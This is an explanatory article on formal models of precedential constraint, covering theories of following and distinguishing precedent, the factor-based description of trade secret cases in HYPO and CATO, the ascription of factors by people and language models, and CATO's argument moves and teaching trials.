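# Formal Models of Precedential Constraint: Working Out What Past Decisions Require

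## Precedent and the question of what past decisions require

A precedent is a decided case that later decision-makers must respect when a similar case comes before them. Courts in England, the United States and other common law countries, where judges' decisions are a source of law, use precedents every day, but spelling out exactly what a set of past decisions requires has proved much harder. Since the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence and law, and later logicians and philosophers, have built formal models to do this. These models represent cases precisely enough that a person or a program can check whether past decisions allow only one outcome in a new case or both.

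### Following, distinguishing and overruling

Most lawsuits create no precedent, because the parties agree about the law and disagree only about what happened. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond explains in *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) that precedents come from disputes over the law itself. The judgment in such a dispute typically contains the facts, the legal question, the court's reasoning, its ruling on the question, and the outcome (which party wins).

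Lamond's running example concerns a trustee, a person who holds property on someone else's behalf, who wrongly gives some of that property away. The beneficiary, the person the trust was meant to benefit, sues the recipient. Three facts favor the beneficiary: the recipient got trust property, got it through a breach of trust, and paid nothing. Two facts favor the recipient: the trustee had the legal power to transfer the property, and the recipient acted in good faith. Suppose the court orders the recipient to return the property and bases its ruling on the three facts that favor the beneficiary. Lawyers call that ruling the *ratio decidendi*, or ratio for short. It is the only part of the judgment that binds later courts.

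A decision by able judges might give a later judge reason to think it correct. Common law precedents are also binding. They are part of the law, so a later court must follow them even if it thinks the earlier court made a mistake. This practice is called *stare decisis*, Latin for standing by things decided. Lamond points out that the doctrine could have been weaker, binding courts only to decisions that were not mistaken. It would still have been useful, because some disputes have no single right answer under the existing law.

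One of the two ways a court can avoid a precedent it dislikes is to overrule it, which means declaring it wrong and removing its force. Only some courts have this power. A higher court can overrule a lower court's decisions, and most appeal courts can overrule their own in limited circumstances. Formal models offer limited help in deciding when to overrule. *Precedential Constraint, its Scope and Strength* (Alexander, 2011) concludes that no algorithm for this decision is available.

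A court that distinguishes a precedent leaves it standing but declines to follow it because of a relevant difference between the two cases. Any court may do this, however junior. Suppose a later recipient of trust property also paid nothing, but used the property as security for a loan before anyone complained. A court could let her keep it because she relied on the gift. The earlier ruling does not settle her case, even though every fact in its ratio is present.

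No two cases are alike in every respect, though, so if any difference at all were enough, precedents would bind nobody.

### Emma, Max and the television

John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, illustrates the problem with a household example in *The Logic of Precedent* (Horty (2025)). Jack and Jo have two children and have agreed to treat each other's decisions about them as precedents. One night Emma, who is nine, asks Jo whether she can stay up and watch TV. Emma has done her chores and her homework but has not finished her dinner. Jo says yes, on the grounds that Emma is nine. This seems to create a new household rule that children aged nine or older can stay up and watch TV.

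The next day Max, who is twelve, puts the same request to Jack. Max has also done his chores and left his dinner unfinished, but he has not done his homework. Jack refuses because of the homework. Max complains that the rule covers him. Jack answers that Emma had done her homework, and that the rule should have an exception for children who have not.

Jack's answer sounds reasonable, and common lawyers argue this way. But he has rewritten Jo's rule just when it would have gone against him. If he can do that whenever he dislikes the result, it is hard to see how Jo's decision bound him at all.

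### Rules that later courts must apply as they stand

One response is that Max is right. Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, two American legal theorists, defend this position in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2004) and its longer published Spanish version, *Los jueces como creadores de reglas* (2010). They want courts to treat the rules of earlier decisions as "serious rules". Under this approach, a court finds the rule that covers the dispute and applies it, without asking whether another outcome would be better all things considered. A court with the authority to do so can overrule a bad rule, but no court can make an exception for the case at hand.

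Alexander and Sherwin concede that following the rules set by past decisions sometimes gives the wrong answer. In their view, a flawless judge with complete information would do best to weigh each dispute afresh, giving past decisions only the weight that comes from people having relied on them. Real judges make mistakes. In particular, they tend to undervalue predictability, because they see the two parties in court but not the many people who have planned their affairs around an earlier decision. Any general rule will produce some bad results, but nobody can be trusted to pick these out one by one, because anyone who tried would be open to the same errors that the rule exists to prevent. Alexander and Sherwin bet that judges who follow rules will make fewer or less serious mistakes overall than judges who each decide as they think best.

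That is partly an empirical assumption, and Alexander and Sherwin support it with general points about human judgment, not with a comparison of legal systems. They also concede that courts are not ideal rule-makers, since a judge who announces a rule has only one dispute clearly in view. Their position also does not describe what courts do, because courts routinely distinguish precedents. This does not refute Alexander and Sherwin, who are recommending a practice, but anyone who wants to model the reasoning of actual common law courts needs a different account.

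### Rules that later courts may narrow

Many legal theorists side with Jack. Edward Levi, in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949), wrote that legal rules "change from case to case and are remade with each case", and he regarded this as indispensable to the law's development. Horty calls the view that courts may adapt rules in this way the standard model of precedent. It needs some limit on the remaking, and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz supplied one, drawing on earlier work by A. W. B. Simpson. A later court may change a precedent's rule only if the change meets both of these conditions:

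1. The change only narrows the rule, by adding a further requirement for the rule to apply.
2. The narrowed rule still supports the original outcome in the case that introduced it, and in any other case in which a court relied on it.

Jack's exception passes because "Children aged nine or older can stay up, unless they have not done their homework" is narrower than Jo's rule and still lets Emma stay up to watch TV. Two other rules would also keep Max from the TV, but they fail. "Girls can stay up" gives the right result for Emma, but it does not merely narrow Jo's rule, because it also lets a seven-year-old girl stay up. "Children aged nine or older who have finished their dinner can stay up" does narrow Jo's rule, but it would not justify letting Emma stay up, because she had not finished her dinner.

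Raz gives a schematic example. A court faces facts *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*, decides for outcome X, and announces the rule "if *a*, *b* and *c*, then X". A later case has *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, lacks *e*, and has a new fact *f*. The later court may adopt "if *a*, *b*, *c* and *e*, then X", or "if *a*, *b* and *c* but not *f*, then X", and either rule allows it to decide against X. It may not adopt "if *a*, *b* and *c* but not *d*, then X", because *d* was present in the first case and the court still decided for X. The later court may rely on differences between the two cases, but it may not reopen a question that the earlier court had in front of it.

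Alexander and Sherwin reply that there will always be an *f*. They imagine a driver who is hurt when a car sold with defective tires collapses on the road, and who loses the suit against the seller. Later another driver is hurt in the same way in an expensive car. The earlier judge never mentioned the price, so a court that wants the opposite result can assume that the first car was cheap and call that the difference. To dismiss price as irrelevant, the court needs some standard of relevance, and they suspect that any such standard will be an unannounced rule. Raz adds that a court should choose the change that most improves the rule, but Alexander and Sherwin find this too vague to constrain anyone.

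This objection seems correct if the two conditions are taken alone, because they don't limit which facts can serve as a difference. The formal models deal with it by fixing in advance a list of the facts that matter and the side each one favors. If the price of the car is not on the list, no court can distinguish a case by it. Drawing up the list still requires judgment about relevance, but the same list applies to every case, which makes it much harder to invent a difference to avoid one unwelcome result.

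A further puzzle is why these two conditions should be the right ones. If Jack may improve Jo's rule, why may he do so only by narrowing it? Lamond, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds it equally odd that the lowest court can narrow the highest court's rules, but only in this limited way. If precedents lay down rules, the arrangement looks arbitrary.

### From rules to reasons

Lamond's own solution, in *Do precedents create rules?* (2005), is that precedents do not lay down rules. A precedent is a decision about how the reasons balanced in one particular case, and later courts must treat that decision as correct. Jo weighed Emma's age against the unfinished dinner and decided that the age mattered more. Jack has to accept that, but he does not have to accept anything about unfinished homework, since Jo never weighed it. If Max had done his homework and only left his dinner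 unfinished, Jack could not have refused him because of the dinner without implying that Jo was wrong about Emma.

On this account Raz's conditions no longer look arbitrary, because Jo's weighing of the reasons is consistent with an exception for homework but not with one for dinner. Horty turned the idea into an exact theory, in which each decision sets a priority among reasons and later decisions must be consistent with the priorities already set. He also proved that this theory allows the same decisions as the standard model.

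Lamond acknowledges a weakness in the account. A later court might think that the trust precedent was a mistake, and notice that the new dispute is about land while the old one was about other property. According to Lamond, the court may distinguish the precedent on that ground only if the difference provides a better justification for the opposite outcome than the earlier facts did. If it makes no difference that the property is land, the court must follow the precedent. This assumes that judges can make such comparisons even about decisions they reject, and Alexander has argued that in general they cannot.

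In the formal models, a factor is a fact pattern that a case either has or lacks and that always favors the same side. "Nine or older" is a factor for staying up, and "dinner unfinished" is a factor against. The outcome is the side that won. The case base is the set of precedents that later decisions must respect, and after two evenings Jack and Jo's case base contains two. In the second, Jack decided that unfinished homework outweighs being nine or older and having done one's chores, so if Emma does her chores tomorrow but leaves both her homework and her dinner unfinished, Jo has to send her to bed.

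Horty chose a family for his example partly because he holds that this kind of reasoning is not peculiar to law. In his view, people reason this way constantly, whenever a small group builds up its own norms or someone applies a word whose boundaries past usage has only partly settled (is an electric scooter a vehicle?). Lamond, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that institutions and groups resembling them treat the past as a constraint, whereas an individual who regrets yesterday's choice can simply choose differently today. The two views are closer than they seem, at least for the household, because Jack and Jo had agreed to respect each other's decisions. Without that agreement, Jo's yes would not have constrained later decisions. Horty also defends precedent as a sensible way for groups of people with different priorities to build shared ones, decision by decision.

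### The history of the models and the steps of the task

The formal work began with HYPO, a computer program that argued about American trade secret disputes. Edwina Rissland and her student Kevin Ashley presented it at the first International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law in 1987. According to Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy*, it compared 33 cases along 13 dimensions, which are features that can favor a side more or less strongly. In the 1990s Ashley and Vincent Aleven built CATO to teach law students how to distinguish cases. It covered 148 cases and replaced the dimensions with 26 factors, and most later models have used factors of this kind. Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor then showed how to represent a set of precedents as rules with priorities between them, which enabled logical treatments. Horty published a model that used only the facts and outcomes of precedents in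 2004 and one that also used the courts' reasons in 2011, and brought the work together in *The Logic of Precedent* in 2025.

Different models do different parts of the job. For someone with a case base and a new case, the parts come in roughly this order:

1. Describe every case in the same terms, usually as a set of factors.
2. Compare the new case with the precedents, and find the similarities and differences that each side could argue from.
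3. Test whether the precedents force an outcome, that is, whether only one outcome is consistent with them. Some features come in degrees and some findings depend on other findings, and the test has to allow for both.
4. Measure how many possible cases the precedents leave undecided.
5. Decide what to do if the precedents already contradict one another.
6. Settle the undecided cases by some further method, such as a structured dispute between the two sides, a procedure for working out which arguments survive attack, or an appeal to the purposes that the law serves.
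7. Revise the case base as new decisions come in and courts overrule old ones.

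## Describing cases by factors

Most of the formal models describe a case very briefly. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), a paper on how well language models reason about cases, represents a case as a pair (*F*, *o*), where *F* is the set of factors present and *o* is the party that won, either the plaintiff *p* (the party who sues) or the defendant *d*. A new case has an *F* but no *o* yet.

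Because a factor must always favor the same side, some facts do not fit on a list as they stand. If a fact sometimes helps the plaintiff and sometimes the defendant, whoever draws up the list has to split it into two factors or leave it out. (Some models based on abstract argumentation drop this requirement and compare cases on any features at all.)

### The 26 factors of CATO

The best-known list belongs to CATO, Ashley and Aleven's teaching program. In the trade secret disputes that it covers, the plaintiff, usually a company, claims that the defendant wrongly obtained or used its confidential information. Legal experts distilled the factors, 13 for each side, from accounts of decided cases. Their numbers run from F1 to F27 because F9 is vacant. Here are eight of them, in wording adapted from Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*:

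| Factor | What happened | Favors |
|---|---|---|
| F4 | The defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement with the plaintiff | Plaintiff |
| F6 | The plaintiff adopted security measures | Plaintiff |
| F8 | Access to the plaintiff's information saved the defendant time or expense | Plaintiff |
| F21 | The defendant knew the information was confidential | Plaintiff |
| F10 | The plaintiff disclosed the information to outsiders | Defendant |
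| F16 | Someone could learn the information by reverse engineering, that is, by studying the finished product | Defendant |
| F19 | The plaintiff adopted no security measures | Defendant |
| F25 | The defendant actually reverse-engineered the information | Defendant |

CATO, for example, describes a lawsuit involving Scientology by the factors F4, F6, F10, F12 and F20, with the defendant as the winner. F12 means that the plaintiff's disclosures to outsiders carried confidentiality restrictions, and F20 means that competitors knew the information. In *ANGELIC Secrets*, Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon found it hard to see from these factors how the plaintiff could have lost. They found the explanation in a 1986 newspaper report. The appeal judges had said that state law protects economic secrets but not religious ones, and CATO has no factor for whether a secret is religious.

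### Deciding what goes on the list

A factor list can leave out what decided a case, so it matters who writes the list and which sources they use. For trade secrets, legal scholars had already done much of the work in the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law that sets out what to consider when deciding whether information is a trade secret. In *ANGELIC II*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) describe a method for other areas of law too. They start with the law itself, commentaries and leading cases. When they worked with law firms, they found the firms' leaflets for clients and checklists for staff particularly useful.

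Experts who agree about the law can still draw up different lists of factors. CATO has a factor for the plaintiff that the information saved the defendant time or expense (F8). Atkinson and Bench-Capon replaced this with a factor for the defendant, that the information gave no competitive advantage, because courts typically assume an advantage and the question comes up only when a defendant wants to argue that the information was worthless. The choice of list affects what precedents require. Suppose a plaintiff won a case in which the evidence showed such savings, and a new case is identical except that nobody has mentioned savings. On CATO's list, the new case lacks a plaintiff factor, so the defendant can distinguish the precedent. On the revised list, the two cases have exactly the same factors, so the plaintiff must win.

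Modelers also choose how finely to divide the facts. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues noticed that in several trade secret cases the defendant had learned the secret as the plaintiff's employee, and suggested that the model may need a way to represent this. But each new factor gives later courts another possible ground for distinguishing a precedent, so past decisions settle fewer new cases. If there are too few factors, cases that differ in an important way look the same, and precedents bind where they shouldn't.

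Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* that courts occasionally create new factors as technology and social values change, while most models assume that the list of factors is fixed.

### When a factor is absent

CATO has one factor for security measures (F6) and another for the lack of them (F19), but most of its factors have no such opposite. For example, F26 (deception) favors the plaintiff if the defendant deceived them, but it is not obvious that a defendant who didn't should get credit for honesty. A program that gave the other side a factor for every factor missing from a case description would be making a closed-world assumption, treating whatever the description leaves out as false.

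Aleven went through CATO's factors one by one and listed whether the absence of each counts for the other side. He needed this only to determine when CATO could emphasize a difference between two cases. Horty has also suggested deciding the question factor by factor. In 2002, Rissland and Ashley proposed a stricter test, under which a missing factor counts for the other side only if someone can find a case in which judges said that it does.

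In *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* (2021), Prakken proved that this choice makes no difference in Horty's result model, which uses only the facts and outcomes of precedents, but can make a difference in Horty's reason model, which also uses the reason each court gave.

Suppose a plaintiff won a case with two factors in her favor, deception (F26) and identical products (F18), and none against her, and the court gave only the deception as its reason. In a new case the defendant also used deception, but his product is not identical. In the result model, the precedent does not settle the new case, because the new case is weaker for the plaintiff. Adding "products not identical" as a factor for the defendant changes nothing, because the absence of F18 already makes the case weaker. In the reason model, the plaintiff must win the new case,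 because the earlier court held that deception was enough. But if "products not identical" becomes a factor for the defendant, the later court may decide either way, because the earlier court did not hold that deception outweighs that factor. Prakken proved that in the reason model, adding such factors can free a later court from a precedent but can never bind it to one that did not already bind it.

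Anyone who uses the reason model has to know what it means when a factor is missing from a case's description. The court may have found that the plaintiff made no disclosures to outsiders, or the opinion may not mention disclosures at all. Unlike the result model, the reason model can distinguish these situations, but only if whoever describes the cases records the difference.

### From facts to factors

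Even with a settled list of factors, someone has to decide which ones each case contains. In *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2022) separate this step, called factor ascription, from finding the facts. In common law countries, a jury often decides the facts from the evidence, reasoning much as people do in everyday life. Whether those facts amount to a factor is a legal judgment. Two lawyers may agree on which locks and visitor badges the plaintiff's factory used and still disagree about whether the plaintiff took adequate security measures. The same facts could support F6, F19 or neither, depending on how strict a standard the court applies.

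Some factors can be applied with only an ordinary understanding of words, such as whether the defendant signed an agreement. Others depend on a threshold. In *National Rejectors v. Trieman* (1966), the plaintiff had sent engineering drawings to perhaps 100 customers and bidders without restricting their use, and the court held that this was disclosure to outsiders (F10). F10 would also count against a plaintiff who sent similar drawings to 150 people. The decision does not settle whether F10 applies to a plaintiff who sent them to 90, since the court did not say that 100 was the minimum. A few factors require weighing two quantities against each other, such as the time and money the defendant saved.

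The remaining ascriptions rest on analogy and are the hardest to build into a program. In one case, Boeing gave its design for aircraft windows to a supplier, who later made the same windows for the spare parts market, and the question was whether Boeing had disclosed its secret to an outsider. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model, telling customers or the public counts as disclosure to an outsider, but telling employees or subcontractors doesn't, because a business cannot run without it. The model doesn't list suppliers, so the user has to choose the closest match, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon think she might well choose subcontractors. They admit that relying on the user's judgment is not ideal, but consider it reasonable when the users are lawyers.

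Past decisions guide these judgments too. Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Argument Schemes for Factor Ascription* (2022), give three examples from trade secret law:

- In *Technicon v. Curtis 1000* (1984), the court considered how much time the defendant had spent trying to reverse-engineer the information and held that F16 was not present. That set a precedent for how much effort is too much.
- In *Space Aero v. Darling* (1965), the court held that former employees who had learned the information at work were in a confidential relationship with their employer, even without a signed agreement.
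- In *Arco v. Chemcast* (1980), the court held that the two companies' products were not similar enough to count as identical.

All the factors the court found in *Arco* favored the defendant, so there was nothing to weigh. The case matters as a precedent because of how the court decided which factors were present. A model that stored only the factors and the outcome would leave that out and record only that a defendant wins when every factor favors it. Most formal models represent only decisions about how factors weigh against each other and assume that the factors are given.

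### What a wrong ascription does

Confusing F16 with F25 is a small mistake that can matter a lot. F16 means that someone could reverse-engineer the information, and F25 means that the defendant did. Suppose the plaintiff won the only precedent in the case base, which has F6 (security measures), F21 (the defendant knew the information was confidential) and F16. The new case also has F6 and F21, and the defendant's engineers learned the secret by buying the product and taking it apart.

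Omitting a factor can make an undecided case look forced. If the person describing the new case records F16 but omits F25, the case as described has exactly the same factors as the precedent, and the plaintiff must win. If she also records F25, as she should, the defendant can distinguish the precedent because he has a factor that the earlier court never weighed. Either outcome is then consistent with the precedent.

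A mistake in describing the precedent does more damage, because it affects every later case. If someone wrongly records F25 in the precedent, the case base implies that security measures and knowledge of confidentiality together outweigh actual reverse engineering, which no court decided. Any later defendant who reverse-engineered the product would then lose to a plaintiff with those two factors, unless he had another factor on his side.

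Errors like these have occurred in research data. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues tested an outcome-prediction program on 32 trade secret cases, and it got 29 right. Besides the Scientology case, it got *Space Aero* and *Goldberg v. Medtronic* wrong, and the researchers traced both failures to the case descriptions. The description of *Space Aero* included F19, no security measures, although the court had found the plaintiff's precautions reasonably sufficient. It also had no factor for the confidential relationship. The description of *Goldberg* included F27, disclosure in a public forum. But the court had held that Medtronic could not escape its duty of confidence by pointing to lawful means of getting the idea, because it had not used them. As with F16 and F25, the difference between what the defendant could have done and what it did was important.

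With corrected descriptions, the program got 31 of the 32 cases right. That figure somewhat overstates its accuracy, because the researchers looked for mistakes after seeing which predictions had failed. The descriptions of cases it got right could contain mistakes too.

### Getting programs to ascribe factors

Marking the factors in cases by hand is slow, and researchers have long been trying to automate it. *Automatically classifying case texts and predicting outcomes* (Ashley and Brüninghaus, 2009) describes SMILE, a program that assigns factors to a text about the facts of a dispute, and a companion program, IBP, which then predicts the winner. SMILE worked on law students' summaries, which are much easier to classify than judges' opinions. Its results were still much weaker than IBP's, though the two programs together had some success at predicting outcomes from text.

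Detecting factors in full cases is harder. In *Computer-Assisted Creation of Boolean Search Rules for Text Classification*, Westermann, Šavelka and colleagues (2021) tried to detect a single factor, F6 (security measures), in a collection of 172 trade secret cases that experts had labeled. They trained on only 33 cases and tested on 70% of the collection. They compared four machine learning methods with search rules that people wrote with the help of a statistical tool, and scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that have the factor) and recall (the share of cases with the factor that the method finds). The scores ran from 0.53 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect. One method found every case with security measures, but half the cases it flagged did not have them. The hand-written rules scored 0.63 and had the highest precision, 0.65. While writing the rules,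 the researchers found a mistake in the experts' labels.

In *Explaining Factor Ascription*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2021) argue that a program that predicts legal decisions should also explain why it ascribes particular factors to a case. A losing party who learns that F19 (no security measures) outweighed everything in her favor will want to know why the program ascribed that factor to her case. They propose combining machine learning with an explicit model of the law.

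Large language models have made it possible to try having a program draw up the list of factors itself. Gray and colleagues worked with a random sample of 174 American court opinions about whether police had reasonable suspicion of drug trafficking when they detained a driver. They first had GPT-4 extract the court's analysis from each opinion. In 103 cases checked against an attorney's choices, the extracted passages contained nearly all the factors they should have, with an average recall of 0.97. The researchers then gave language models the analysis sections of 50 cases in batches of ten, along with a definition of a factor and an example from trade secret law, and asked for the factors. Finally, either a person unfamiliar with this area of law or a language model merged and tidied the resulting lists.

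To test a list, Gray and colleagues had language models mark its factors in the cases and then trained two standard statistical methods to predict the outcomes. They measured the predictions by a correlation on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance:

| List of factors | Who marked the cases | Scores of the two methods |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' list | An expert | 0.56 and 0.66 |
| Experts' list | Llama 3 | 0.52 and 0.61 |
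| Experts' list | GPT-4o | 0.32 and 0.41 |
| Discovered by a model, tidied by a person | Llama 3 | 0.56 and 0.46 |
| Discovered by a model, tidied by a person | GPT-4o | 0.30 and 0.31 |

When a language model did the tidying as well, no score exceeded 0.36. The models also found a factor, or a more specific version of one, that could be added to the experts' list. The test set was a fifth of the sample, about 35 cases, so the smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance. Predicting outcomes is also only an indirect test, because a list can predict well without containing the reasons courts acted on. Still, the same experts' list gave quite different results depending on which model marked the cases, which suggests that ascription was a large part of the difficulty.

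*LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) combines statistical screening with a language model's reading of the text, and claims high precision in extracting legal factors. High precision means that few of the reported factors are wrong, but it doesn't rule out missed factors like the one that caused the problem in the F25 example.

Zhang and Ashley asked instead whether language models already distinguish CATO's factors internally. They studied three small open models, two from the Qwen3 family and one from Gemma 2. Another language model wrote passages of two to four sentences, each built around one factor, and two more models checked the labels. The final collection had 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without. People who reviewed 220 of the passages without seeing the labels agreed with the labels on 217.

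As a model reads, it computes lists of numbers called activations. For each factor, Zhang and Ashley trained a simple classifier to detect from the activations whether a passage contained it. They scored each classifier by how reliably it ranked passages with the factor above passages without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers for all 26 factors scored at least 0.998 in all three models. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A single well-chosen feature scored about 0.95 on average and five together about 0.99, while five random ones scored between 0.53 and 0.58. In the smallest model, the same feature was best for both F16 and F25, so it alone may not distinguish "could" from "did".

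Zhang and Ashley acknowledge that these scores are less impressive than they look. A classifier that used only the words and word pairs in each passage, with no language model, also separated the passages almost perfectly. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the models represent the legal concept or just the vocabulary that goes with it. They suggest testing passages with similar wording but different legal facts, such as one in which someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures.

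The passages also leave out most of what makes ascription hard. They are a few sentences long, while a real opinion may spread the relevant facts over many pages, with several factors present and some of the facts in dispute. Because the researchers kept a passage only if the checks confirmed its intended factor, they probably removed many of the borderline examples, which are the ones people go to court over. They also did not test whether the models use these features when answering legal questions, though they propose suppressing or amplifying a feature to see whether the model's answers change.

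## Comparing cases, arguing from them and predicting outcomes: HYPO, CATO and IBP

Once cases are described in the same terms, a lawyer can look for precedents that resemble the new case and were decided in favour of her client's side, and prepare answers to the ones her opponent will cite. HYPO finds both kinds of precedent and sets out the arguments for each side. CATO also identifies which differences between two cases are worth arguing about, and IBP uses the comparisons to predict who will win.

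### How HYPO ranks precedents

Two cases can be alike in law even when their facts look very different. Bench-Capon mentions a line of decisions in which courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car, because each was dangerous without looking dangerous. HYPO therefore compares cases by dimensions instead of raw facts. One of its 13 dimensions is the number of people to whom the plaintiff voluntarily disclosed the secret. Another rates the plaintiff's security measures on an eight-point scale, from minimal precautions up to nondisclosure agreements with employees.

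A dimension does not have to apply to every case. If the defendant bribed the plaintiff's employee to change jobs, that strongly favors the plaintiff. The absence of a bribe does not help the defendant, so HYPO leaves the dimension out of cases without one.

HYPO collects every precedent that shares at least one applicable dimension with the new case and orders these precedents by how "on point" they are. One precedent is more on point than another if it shares with the new case every dimension that the other one shares, plus at least one more. Suppose three dimensions apply to the new case: disclosures, security measures and the time the defendant saved. A precedent that shares all three is more on point than one that shares only disclosures and security measures. But if one precedent shares disclosures and security measures, and another shares only the time saved, neither outranks the other.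 HYPO does not rank the first higher for sharing more dimensions, because that would treat every dimension as equally important.

A side should cite a precedent that it won and that is as on point as possible, provided that the opponent won none that is more on point.

With hundreds of cases, it might have been possible to use statistics to find the boundary between the plaintiff's wins and the defendant's, but HYPO had far too few, and many of them used no more than four or five dimensions. Rissland and Ashley also wanted to model how lawyers reason, which does not involve fitting curves.

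### One dispute in three steps

Bench-Capon illustrates HYPO with *USM v. Marson Fastener* (1979), a Massachusetts dispute over the manufacture of blind rivets that mainly concerned whether the security measures had been adequate. The three highest-ranked precedents are *Space Aero*, *Automated Systems* and *Crown Industries*. *Space Aero* shares three dimensions with the new case. *Automated Systems* shares only two, at least one of which is not among those three, so neither case is more on point than the other. Of the three precedents, the plaintiff won only *Space Aero*.

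HYPO arranges the argument in three steps, called plies. Oral argument in the United States Supreme Court follows the same pattern.

USM, the plaintiff, begins by citing *Space Aero*. Its lawyer points to the three dimensions the two cases share and argues that the court should decide for USM, as the earlier court decided for the plaintiff.

The defendant can then respond in two ways. First, he can distinguish *Space Aero*. USM had disclosed its secrets to outsiders and the plaintiff in *Space Aero* had not, so USM's case is weaker. He can also point to a difference of degree on a shared dimension, for example if the secret had saved the defendant in *Space Aero* far more time and money than it saved Marson. Second, he can cite counterexamples, which are precedents for his own side that are at least as on point as the plaintiff's, such as *Automated Systems* and *Crown Industries*.

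Finally, USM's lawyer rebuts for the plaintiff. She can distinguish the two counterexamples as Marson's lawyer distinguished *Space Aero*. For example, if the plaintiff in *Crown Industries* took weaker precautions than USM, that plaintiff's defeat is a poor guide to USM's case. She can also emphasize USM's strengths by finding a plaintiff who won with weaker precautions. And she can try to show that USM's disclosures are not fatal by finding a plaintiff who disclosed a secret to at least as many outsiders and still won. If she finds one, courts have ruled both ways at that level of disclosure, which suggests that something else decides such cases.

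HYPO can also produce the argument with the roles reversed, so that Marson opens with *Crown Industries* and USM answers with *Space Aero*, but it does not determine which side has the stronger argument.

HYPO takes its name from Rissland's earlier work on hypothetical cases. When a new case falls between precedents with opposite outcomes, a lawyer can vary its facts, asking for example whether USM would still deserve to win if it had told five outsiders, or five hundred. People's intuitions about the variants can suggest where the line between the two outcomes should fall. Bench-Capon thinks the finished program made less use of this idea than one might have hoped.

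### Which differences matter: CATO's hierarchy

HYPO can list the differences between two cases, but it has no systematic way to answer an opponent who says a difference is unimportant. CATO has one, and its factors make the differences easy to find.

Only some differences help the side that wants to avoid a precedent. If the plaintiff won the precedent, the defendant can use a plaintiff factor that the precedent has and the new case lacks, or a defendant factor that the new case has and the precedent lacks. Every other difference makes the new case stronger for the plaintiff, so mentioning it weakens the defendant's argument.

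CATO then organizes the factors into a hierarchy. The top level contains five issues, such as whether the parties had a confidential relationship. The middle level contains intermediate factors, which CATO calls abstract factors, and the bottom level contains the factors themselves. F21 (the defendant knew the information was confidential) supports the intermediate factor that the defendant had notice of confidentiality, which in turn supports a confidential relationship. A link can also oppose a finding, as F19 (no security measures) opposes the finding that the plaintiff made efforts to maintain secrecy, which F6 (security measures) supports. Links can be strong or weak.

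When factors support opposite conclusions, it is sometimes obvious which one prevails. If the plaintiff signed a waiver of confidentiality, for example, the waiver cancels an earlier nondisclosure agreement. But if a defendant deceived the plaintiff and also reverse-engineered the product, Bench-Capon doubts that any general rule can determine whether he used questionable means. The hierarchy also does not explain why these findings matter in law, which is close to the objection that Donald Berman and Carole Hafner raised against HYPO.

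An arguer can downplay a distinction by pointing to another factor in the case that matters for the same reason. Suppose a plaintiff won a precedent in which the defendant got the secret by deception (F26). The new defendant deceived nobody but used invasive techniques (F22), perhaps photographing the new plaintiff's unfinished factory from the air. He distinguishes the precedent because it involved deception. The new plaintiff replies that both factors support the same intermediate factor, questionable means, so the two defendants committed the same wrong in different ways.

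To emphasize a distinction, an arguer shows that the case without the distinguishing factor has nothing else that supports the same conclusion. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* gives an example with two companies that each sued a former employee. The company in the precedent lost, and the only factor in that case was that it had no security measures (F19). The company in the new case also had no security measures, and it had waived its employees' confidentiality agreement (F23), but its employee knew that the information was confidential (F21). The second company cannot use F23 as a distinction, because F23 favors the side that won the precedent. It can use F21, by arguing that nothing in the earlier case suggested that the employee had notice of confidentiality, so the earlier court had no basis for finding a confidential relationship.

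Sometimes one side can emphasize a distinction and the other can downplay it, because they are looking at different levels of the hierarchy. Suppose that the defendant won the precedent even though he had used invasive techniques (F22). The new case involves no invasive techniques, but the defendant's product is identical to the plaintiff's (F18). The plaintiff argues that identical products show that the defendant used the information, and that nothing in the precedent showed this. The defendant replies at a higher level of the hierarchy, arguing that identical products and invasive techniques are both evidence of misappropriation, and that the earlier court decided for the defendant despite such evidence.

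Whether this distinction is significant depends on how far up the hierarchy the defendant may go to find a substitute factor. In Bench-Capon's account of CATO, only factors directly under the same intermediate factor can substitute for each other, so the distinction would be significant. The rules in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* allow a substitute at any level, so it would not be. This makes distinctions easier to downplay, because more factors count as substitutes at higher levels.

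### What students learned from CATO

CATO taught eight kinds of argument, called argument moves, which Aleven and Ashley (1997) list in *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills*: comparing the new case to a favorable precedent, distinguishing an unfavorable one, downplaying a distinction, emphasizing a distinction, citing a favorable case to highlight strengths, citing one to show that weaknesses are not fatal, and answering an opponent's case with a counterexample that is either more on point or equally on point. HYPO already had several of these. Downplaying and emphasizing distinctions were new, because they need the hierarchy.

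Aleven and Ashley tested CATO for three weeks in a first-year legal writing course at the University of Pittsburgh School of Law. One group of students used the program while a control group learned in small groups with a highly experienced instructor. The CATO students' basic skills showed a statistically significant improvement, about as large as the control group's, which is a good result because few students get small-group teaching from an experienced instructor. But the CATO students were less well prepared to write a legal memo, which requires combining many arguments.

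Aleven and Ashley also had CATO take the tests, with graders who did not know which answers came from the program. It was among the best in the class on the argument skills test but below average on the memo. Its students had the same weakness, which suggests that the model itself lacks something a good memo needs. *Using a Well-Structured Model to Teach in an Ill-Structured Domain* describes a likely gap: CATO represents the structure of arguments but relatively little background knowledge. The paper also reports a study of 17 beginning law students, in which students who used CATO with a human tutor did no better or worse than students in ordinary classes. A study this small could have detected only a large difference.

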